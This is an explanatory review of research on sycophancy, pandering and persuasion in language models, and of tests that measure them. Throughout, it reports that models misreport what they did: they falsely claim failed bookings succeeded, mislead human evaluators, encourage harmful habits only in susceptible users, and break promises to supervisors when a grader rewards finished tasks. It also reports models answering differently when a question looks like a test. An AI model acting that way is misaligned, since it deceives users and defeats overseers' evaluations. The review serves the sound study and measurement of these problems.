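| Change in outputs people judged correct | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
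| Wrong outputs people accepted, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs people accepted, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Actual accuracy barely improved in any of the three setups. After training, the reading model supported its wrong answers with selective quotations, more believable invented statistics, and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones could pass every test people wrote for them.

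Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup may explain much of this. The training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples then lacked enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model couldn't recognize it either, because its input didn't include the passage.

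Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages for both models, step-by-step reasoning, and Llama 3.1 in place of the older Llama 2. This time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened and withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original setup. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or its prompt as well as on the missing text.

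This challenge doesn't refute all the evidence. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. The training code also cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues write in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique on LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result. In a reply included in the same post, Wen and colleagues defend shortening the passages as common practice in training software and say they withheld the passage from the reward model because real people lack the time to check long articles.

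The two sides' results are compatible if training on approval makes answers more accurate when the model can find the truth and the judge can recognize it, and otherwise only makes them more convincing. The two sides disagree mainly about how typical these conditions are.

### Selective truths and vague wording

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines statements that mislead without being plainly false. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for the truth. One form is *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression, as when an assistant tells a customer that a fund has had strong returns but leaves out the high risks. Another is *weasel words*, vague phrases such as "many experts say" that avoid a firm claim. The paper also includes empty rhetoric and confident claims without evidence.

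The main experiment used a simulated shop. A user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant had private information about whether the cheapest product had it. The researchers compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
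| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The three situations were equally common, so the assistant's information supported about 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterward. A shopper would therefore learn much less from the trained assistant's claim that the product had the feature.

The assistant could have made more false claims because it had become worse at telling what was true. To check this, Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave each answer as a measure of its belief. They then compared those beliefs with its claims:

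Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims|

An index near 0 means the model's claims depend closely on its beliefs, although a model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0. An index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated. After training, the model asserted claims much more often, even those it gave a low probability. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth but, for the most part, not more confused about it.

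This is close to *pandering* in the strict sense, since the assistant had better information but gave a contrary answer that would please the user. It differs from most sycophancy because the user had expressed a wish instead of a belief. A model trained this way might tell someone who hopes for a tax refund that one is coming, even if the person has no opinion about tax policy.

The evidence on vagueness is weaker. Liang and colleagues report that weasel words were the most common of the four forms when models answered political questions. But the models tested included finished products such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not compared with versions from before training on approval. The result therefore doesn't show that raters reward vagueness, though they might well do so, given that voters choose vague candidates about as often as precise ones.

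Vagueness is also hard to score. "Some economists expect slower growth" is vague, but it may accurately summarize a real dispute. When people labeled examples of the four forms, their agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI judge matched the majority's label 70% to 90% of the time, but that label is an unreliable standard when people agree so little. The shop experiment is more convincing because a table of product features shows whether each claim had support.

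### Treating susceptible users differently

A model can also learn to mislead only the people who reward it for doing so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They trained the assistant toward the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst, then repeated the process with the new version.

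The first experiments used only users whose ratings rewarded bad behavior. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, the booking system failed, and users gave poor ratings if they heard about the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model already tended to agree with them, and after training it endorsed even their most extreme views, so the same training taught it to take opposite positions with different users.

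Williams and colleagues then trained a model on therapy-like conversations in which most users approved of sound advice, but a small minority approved when the assistant encouraged a harmful habit. Each prompt included background on the user, which described some people as independent and others as easily influenced or too reliant on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the background didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, so the model could learn from other differences between the groups.

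Such a small group can have this effect because each answer gets its own rating, so encouraging a harmful habit in one private conversation doesn't lower the model's ratings in others.

Targeting also makes the behavior hard to find. If a model gives harmful answers to only 2% of users, 100 randomly chosen conversations will include an average of two with harmful answers. In standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Those tests didn't include the kinds of users and conversations that the model had learned to treat differently.

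The model's written reasoning offered little protection against harmful advice. Williams and colleagues took a model trained with 10% susceptible users, had it reason before answering, and found that it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" and caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answers.

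Removing bad examples from the training data helped in some settings, but in another it led the model to replace one harmful behavior with a different one. When a second model screened out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. This also avoided complaints about the error, and it was harder for the screening model to detect.

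These results depend on users whose preferences the researchers chose. The study shows what a model can learn if some people reward harmful answers and can be identified from their messages or profiles, but not how many real people reward such answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o update five months later is not evidence of targeting in a real product, because the company described a general change in the model's behavior.

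Hired raters are harder to target than users. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about which rater will score an answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. A rater who has been talking with the model is an exception, because the conversation may reveal something about them.

### Campaigning for simulated voters

El and Zou (2025) ran the experiment closest to an election campaign. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write campaign statements for congressional candidates. They gave each model a candidate's biography and told it to be compelling but faithful to the biography. The model wrote two versions of a one-paragraph speech, and 20 simulated voters, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version most voters preferred. In a second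 method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments on the speeches.

GPT-4o then checked speeches for new candidates. It labeled a speech *disinformation* if the speech contained numbers that were not in the biography, and *populist* if it used charged language such as "take back" or "the system is broken". In one example, the model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution before training, but wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" afterward.

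The table shows the results of training with text feedback. Vote share is measured against the untrained model, so a gain of 4.9 points means the trained model won 54.9% to 45.1%. The last two columns give relative changes in the share of speeches that GPT-4o flagged.

| Simulated voters and model | Gain in vote share | Disinformation | Populist language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters with life stories, Qwen | 3.0 points | +26.8% | +11.9% |
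| Voters with life stories, Llama | 4.9 points | +26.2% | +8.5% |
| Voters with demographic profiles, Qwen | 4.9 points | +7.9% | +21.7% |
| Voters with demographic profiles, Llama | 7.1 points | +2.0% | +16.8% |

The relative changes make the effect sound larger than it was. With voters who had life stories, Llama's disinformation rate rose from 5.1% to 6.4% of speeches, and populist language rose from 23.0% to 25.0%. The paper's abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language, but those increases are from Qwen, trained with the other method.

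The increase in populist language is the more reliable finding because it appeared with both models, both training methods and both kinds of voters. The change in disinformation, such as invented numbers, depended on the kind of voter. With voters based on demographic profiles, the models gained more votes, but the average change in disinformation across both training methods was zero.

The labels also cover statements that may be true or sincere. A number may be correct even if it is missing from a biography. Populist language can express a candidate's real views, and El and Zou acknowledge that it can reflect genuine public feeling. They treat it as a warning sign because it can oversimplify issues and divide people.

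El and Zou ran similar contests for shoppers and social media readers, with mixed results. When Qwen learned to write posts that readers would like, it gained 7.5 points over its untrained version, and the share of its posts with numbers missing from the source article rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama gained 2.4 points, and its share of such posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Competing for approval therefore sometimes leads to more made-up details.

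The simulated voters represent an electorate poorly. Those with life stories included film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The simulated voters saw only the two speeches, whereas real voters can look up a claim or hear an opponent dispute it. El and Zou note that people with outside knowledge might penalize invented facts.

The researchers tested one result on people. In 56.2% of 925 comparisons, participants said a product description from the trained Llama would make them more likely to buy than one from the original model. This was close to the result with simulated shoppers. But only 38 people made those 925 choices, and the significance test treated every choice as independent, so the result is less certain than its very small p-value suggests. It also concerns shopping, so it is weak evidence of how real voters would react.

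This experiment reproduces only part of what a candidate does. The model didn't know who the voters were, and all 20 read the same two speeches. It could therefore learn to please a majority but, unlike the model that Williams and colleagues trained, it couldn't learn to tailor its position to each person.

### When the grader and the user want different things

In many of these experiments, the person receiving the answer also decided how much reward it earned. In ordinary training, the reward often comes from a separate grader, such as a hired rater, a reward model or a program that runs tests, and the grader's standards may differ from the user's. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows the grader or the user when the two disagree.

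Observing a model's usual behavior can't answer this, because an answer that pleases the user often pleases the grader too. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained each copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, graders preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. They then measured

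gap = (how often the model uses a style when it believes graders prefer it and users don't) − (how often it uses that style when it believes the reverse)

A positive gap means the model follows graders' preferences more than users'. For example, the gap is 30 percentage points if a copy trained to believe that graders prefer double quotation marks uses them in 70% of its programs, and a copy trained to believe that users prefer them uses them in 40%. The study itself converted the percentages to log-odds before averaging. The researchers put these beliefs into the training data instead of the prompt because a model might recognize a stated preference as a test.

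They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one reinforcement-learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little during training when the conflict didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leadership. Later versions had therefore become more responsive to beliefs about the grader in particular, rather than to everything the documents taught them.

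Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could not finish the task without it. In the invented documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed, with one valuing a completed task and the other valuing honesty.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
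|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could look more honest than the early one or much less honest, depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. A similar pattern appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

These results may not apply directly to political answers. The grader in the documents was an automated system for scoring code, not a person with opinions. The evidence that grader-following grew during training comes from a single run, and the versions tested lacked the safety training a released model would have. Højmark and colleagues also expect the behavior to vary with the situation, so a model might respond mainly to signs of user satisfaction in ordinary chat and to the grader when writing code.

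The method was also less reliable at detecting a preference for users than for other audiences. When the researchers tested it on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, it usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favoring the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, though its gaps had still moved toward users. This kind of error could distort how strongly o3 seemed to prefer the grader at any one point, but it doesn't readily explain why the preference grew.

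If the finding extends to conversation, the voters in the comparison with candidates are in effect the hired raters. Candidates make promises to the people who vote, but the users who later read a model's answers have no vote in its training. A model that gives a progressive and a conservative opposite answers about taxes would be doing so because it learned that raters reward agreement with whoever is asking, although it may seem to be trying to win over each user.

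The same model might give both users a balanced answer if it had learned that graders reward balance. Choosing graders who do so might therefore reduce tailoring, but even-handed answers also become harder to trust, because a model could be balanced when a question resembles a test of political bias and agreeable when it resembles a private chat. The late version of o3 similarly kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed about the grader.

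Researchers could test this by adapting the method to politics. They could teach one copy of a model that graders reward agreement while users want balance, and teach another that graders reward balance while users want agreement. They could then ask each copy the tax question twice, posing once as a progressive and once as a conservative. The first copy should tailor its answers more if the model follows graders, and the second should do so if it follows users.

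## What agreeable and persuasive answers do to the people who hear them

People can approve of a message without changing their minds. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people who like a message are often persuaded by it, but that making a message more likable doesn't necessarily change attitudes. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their own ideology. Those ratings are a kind of approval, and they don't show that anyone's opinion changed. Researchers have to measure people's beliefs to find out whether an answer changed those beliefs.

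### Affirmation in personal disputes

The most detailed evidence on agreeable answers concerns personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

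The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be the average of the three figures above, in percentage points, since the 51 can't be a relative increase over the forum's rate of zero. The rates count only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action. For a typical model, 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice got such an answer.

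Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how such answers affect people. (The study's 2025 preprint covered only two of them, with 1,604 participants.) In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read an answer telling them they were in the right or in the wrong. In the other, a live experiment, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse.

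The table shows the estimated difference between the sycophantic and critical answers, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | Imagined dispute, credited to a human or an AI | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
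| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI 6% to 9% more. In an exploratory analysis of the letters they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical answer and 50% after a sycophantic one.

In these experiments, approval and influence went together, except when the supposed author of the answer changed. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had, although AI had produced all of them. People rated the supposedly human answers higher in quality and trusted them more, but the label made no significant difference to how far an answer changed their view of the dispute.

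### Agreement compared with neutrality

The experiments compared affirming answers with condemning ones and had no neutral adviser, so part of each difference may come from critical answers persuading people that they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often took "neutral" answers as quiet approval.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not lead them to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that agreement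 may do less harm than a comparison with a critical adviser implies.

In a three-week study with 1,364 participants, those who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI every other day felt more certain of their views than those who talked to a challenging AI, but not significantly more than those who talked to a neutral one. The sycophantic AI's users rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family.

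In a separate test, 500 people tried all three AIs without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Their most distinctive reasons were that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In another of the studies, participants rated the sycophantic AI higher than the neutral one for emotional support but no higher for information. Users can apparently prefer an agreeable answer without finding it more informative, which is a problem for a developer who treats a thumbs-up as a sign of quality.

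In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and someone else. They thought well of chatbots that seemed enthusiastic and poorly of those that seemed eager to ingratiate themselves, and they had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. A model trained on such judgments might learn to agree warmly and avoid obvious flattery, which would make its sycophancy harder to notice.

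### Agreement on political questions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement also strengthens political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. In the first, 1,083 Americans briefly discussed gun control with GPT-4o (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The researchers told the chatbot to validate some participants' views and question others'. A control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal health care.

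Talking with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking with the questioning chatbot made them less so. People still preferred the validating chatbot and saw it as unbiased, but saw the questioning one as highly biased.

The third experiment separated two parts of an agreeable answer, one-sided facts and validation. Some chatbots gave facts supporting the user's side or the opposing side, and others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, and validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

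Mere agreement can make a careful listener more certain. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) observes that a chatbot is likely to respond approvingly whether someone asks if movies are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. Suppose a user is 80% sure that a tax would raise more than ten billion dollars and believes that the chatbot gets such questions right 90% of the time. If it agrees, those beliefs imply that she should be about 97% sure (0.72 / 0.74). A second user who is 80% sure of the opposite would become about 97% sure of that if the chatbot agreed with him too. If the chatbot agrees with everyone, neither has learned anything, and both should have stayed at 80%. They mistook a reflection of their own opinion for independent evidence. One-sided facts can mislead them in the same way if they assume that the chatbot would have mentioned any good evidence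 against their view.

Some of the findings on self-image are less certain. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one over three weeks and found no significant effect of this kind. The political results also come from chatbots instructed to validate users, so they show what effects agreement can have but don't measure how much ordinary chatbots produce them.

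### Moving people away from what they believe

An answer can *confirm* a belief, strengthening an opinion someone already holds, or *convert* someone, moving them toward an opinion they don't hold. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on how well chatbots change political opinions. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model to persuade the participant of an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

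A typical conversation moved people 9.4 points further toward the assigned position than a control group moved, and it moved those who had initially disagreed by 15.2 points. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people an estimated 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed. With GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

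Personalization made the model only slightly more persuasive. The researchers tried giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that included personal details, and selecting replies with a reward model that used those details. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages customized to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

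These results are only weak evidence about models that change their position to suit each user, as a pandering political candidate does, because in both studies the model had to argue for a fixed position and could adapt only its arguments. Personalization can therefore add very little to a model's ability to change people's minds and still make it much easier for the model to confirm what each user already believes.

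In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 US presidential election. Gabriela Czarnek told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 percentage points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump. These figures measure changes in how strongly people preferred a candidate, not how many switched sides. The effects were about four times those measured for advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Experiments in Canada and Poland also found significant effects.

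In the same study, people's support rose only slightly when a chatbot backed the candidate they already favored, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. Chatbots had more effect on people who opposed the candidate being promoted. Committed supporters have less room to move on a scale of support, so the small increase doesn't mean that agreement is harmless. Agreement may make people more certain, or keep them from reconsidering, without changing whom they prefer.

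The follow-up *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts, which suggests that chatbots' advantage extends to skilled opponents. The contests took place in writing, which favors a speaker that can produce facts almost instantly.

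Participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, whereas outside an experiment, someone who dislikes being contradicted can end the chat. In the election studies, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may differ in real political settings.

### More facts, and more of them wrong

The most effective instruction in the British experiments was to argue with facts and evidence. Conversations in which the model was given this instruction moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that depend on understanding the listener did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive, including "moral reframing", which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values.

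The claims were often wrong, however. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same trade-off with several, but not all, of the changes to the models.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
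|---|---|---|
| Select replies that a reward model expects to change beliefs (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Use the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Train on past persuasive conversations (open models) | No significant change | +4.9 |
| Tell the model to use made-up information (Llama 3.1 405B) | No significant change | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that false claims are a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. A model that quickly produces many claims seems to run out of accurate ones. David Rand, a coauthor of both persuasion studies, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

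In all three countries where Lin and colleagues studied elections, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to the abstract in Rand (2025), *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*. This happened even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts.

### What a reward for approval favors

Hackenburg and colleagues used the best-of-N method described earlier, but fitted their reward model to changes in belief instead of approval. The difference matters most when the listener disagrees. Suppose a model is arguing for a tax that the user opposes. The reply "You're right, this tax would do more harm than good" might score high on approval, but it would score low on persuasion because it would leave the user's opinion unchanged or strengthen it. A list of the tax's benefits might change the user's mind and still get a thumbs-down.

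The results on political agreement suggest that this conflict exists. If participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues had been raters, they would have rewarded the chatbot that made their opinions more extreme and penalized the one that moderated them. Human raters' preference for agreement is small in most published comparisons, but it favors answers that confirm their views over answers that change them, so a model trained on approval won't necessarily become good at changing minds.

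A model trained for approval could still become more persuasive. People reward answers that are clear, confident and full of supporting detail, and those qualities help in an argument. Wen and colleagues' models became better at convincing people of wrong answers even though the researchers had not trained them to change opinions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the earlier one, though OpenAI had given it general training rather than training aimed at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what that training involved, so they can't say whether approval contributed. A direct test would train some copies of a model on approval and others on belief change, then measure both outcomes for each copy.

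A political candidate has to keep existing supporters and win over other voters. An assistant can earn good ratings just by confirming what each user already believes, without the backlash that a campaign risks when an appeal reaches voters it wasn't meant for.

### Do chatbots make people more moderate?

John Burn-Murdoch reached a more hopeful conclusion in the *Financial Times* article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He compared widely used chatbots with tens of thousands of survey answers on policy and society. The answers came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* Burn-Murdoch had earlier used the same data to show that the radical left and right are overrepresented among people who post on social media. He found that all the chatbots, by contrast, "nudge people away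 from the most extreme positions" and toward moderate views that fit expert opinion. On his measure, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek were center-left, and Grok was center-right.

UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" as social science. The survey records what people think, not how their opinions change after they use a chatbot, so describing the chatbots' answers as a nudge assumes that users' opinions shift toward what they read.

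The *Financial Times* analysis and the audits of political tailoring can both be right. The analysis compared chatbots' positions with the public's, while an audit compares the answers that two users get. On Timoneda's scale from 0 to 10, GPT-5.5's average position on abortion ranged from 4.8 to 8.4, depending on the user. If it gave the 4.8 answer to someone at 0 and the 8.4 answer to someone at 10, and each moved halfway toward the answer they read, they would end up at 2.4 and 9.2. The distance between them would shrink from 10 points to 6.8. If both had read an answer at 6.6, it would have shrunk to 5. Tailored answers can thus moderate people, but less than a consistent answer would.

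This works only if users take a milder answer as a reason to moderate their own views. Users who mainly hear that the chatbot supports them may instead become more certain, as participants did with validating chatbots.

Chatbots also appear to drift toward their users' views as a conversation continues. *AI Pandering* had language models play people with various political views, without stating their ideology, in long conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved toward the simulated user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and they pandered most to the most extreme users. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. This conflicts more directly with the *Financial Times* finding, since a chatbot that comes to agree with an extreme user does not push that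 user toward the center. But because the users were simulated, the study measured how far the chatbots moved, not how the conversations would affect a person's beliefs.

An experiment on real readers found a small effect of the kind Burn-Murdoch inferred, but toward the left rather than the center. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, AI-written summaries shifted readers from a roughly moderate position to a somewhat liberal one. When the researchers requested a liberal framing, the summaries made readers across the political spectrum more liberal, while summaries with a conservative framing had a significant effect only on readers who were already conservative.

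## How to test for audience-dependent answers and reduce them

Developers can try to reduce tailoring when collecting ratings, during training, and when the assistant is answering a user. To know whether a change works, they need a test that compares the answers different users receive.

### Building a paired-prompt test

A *paired-prompt test* asks a model the same question while changing only who appears to be asking. The simplest version adds one sentence of self-description, such as "I'm a conservative". Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, testers should run each prompt many times. They should also include an asker who gives a self-description without a political label, in case any introduction changes the answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel had this asker identify as a university researcher, which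 changed each model's share of Democratic-leaning answers by no more than five percentage points, far less than a conservative label did.

Opinion cues need similar care, because a statement of opinion can reveal the speaker's identity. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 900 opinions with no reference to religion, occupation, age group or region, then searched the texts for remaining clues.

Suppose a tester asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, 100 times for each of four askers, and gets these invented results.

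| Asker | For an increase | Against | No position | Left out the case for | Left out the case against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 30 | 10 | 60 | 4 | 6 |
| University researcher | 28 | 11 | 61 | 5 | 6 |
| Progressive | 45 | 5 | 50 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservative | 12 | 28 | 60 | 17 | 3 |

Net support for the increase is +40 points in answers to the progressive (45 − 5) and −16 in answers to the conservative (12 − 28), a gap of 56. With 100 answers per asker, the margin of error on such a gap is about 17 points, so the gap between the political askers is real. The 3-point gap between the researcher and the asker with no description could easily be chance, as could the 10-point difference in how often the model took no position.

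If the progressive and the conservative each asked once, the chance that both got an answer taking their own side would be 13% (0.45 × 0.28). If both got the same mix of answers as the asker with no description, the chance would be 3%. The last two columns measure emphasis, which can differ between users even when the model never takes a side. Testers should also repeat the test with questions on other topics.

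### Allowing for warranted agreement

A model should agree with a user who is right, so testers need to decide whether each claim deserves agreement before they see the model's answer, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. Their grader separates inappropriate agreement from inappropriate pushback, in which a model strongly challenges a valid claim. The grader matched the majority label of three co-authors on 92% of 299 examples and the agreed labels of five experts on 93% of another 99.

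A test should also vary the users' manner, because one in which every user is courteous and open-minded would miss much of the problem. When given no profile, the 14 models in that study agreed inappropriately in 34% of their answers to users who seemed closed to disagreement, but in only 14% of answers to the most open users.

Questions of value have no correct answer to check against, so Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, use 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over how soon to wash the dishes. Each prompt contains both people's accounts in full and asks the model to pick a side. Swapping the labels "my side" and "their side" and the order of the accounts gives 240 prompts. The model is sycophantic if its choice depends on which roommate is the user, but not if it favors the tidier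 roommate every time. The test works without an AI judge or anyone deciding who is right.

GPT-4.1 and a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, both strongly favored the user's side. Presenting a side as the user's own raised GPT-4.1's log-odds of choosing it by an average of 9.34, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. The model had to answer in one word, which probably exaggerates how firmly it would take sides in a longer written reply. In a minority of disputes, GPT-4.1 favored the other side. Christian and Mazor warn against relying on averages because unfairness to one user doesn't make up for favoritism toward another.

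### How developers test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. One question about the border includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and its counterpart includes the claim that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

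The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than the older models. The models were least neutral when answering charged liberal questions. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, the rate among political responses could be as high as 1%.

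This test scores each answer separately, so two answers can both look acceptable and still lean in opposite directions. Some differences between the answers are also warranted, because the five versions of a question ask for different things.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models' answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair presents opposing political perspectives, and the test checks whether the two answers are equally deep, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

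A model could do very well on this measure by arguing with equal enthusiasm for whatever each user believed. Anthropic also counted how many answers acknowledged opposing views, which is more useful for detecting tailoring. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. But many of the prompts asked for a persuasive essay or an argument for one side, and in those cases the user may have wanted a one-sided answer.

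The score also depends on how the grader treats evasion. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked. Overall, GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5, the main grader, on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

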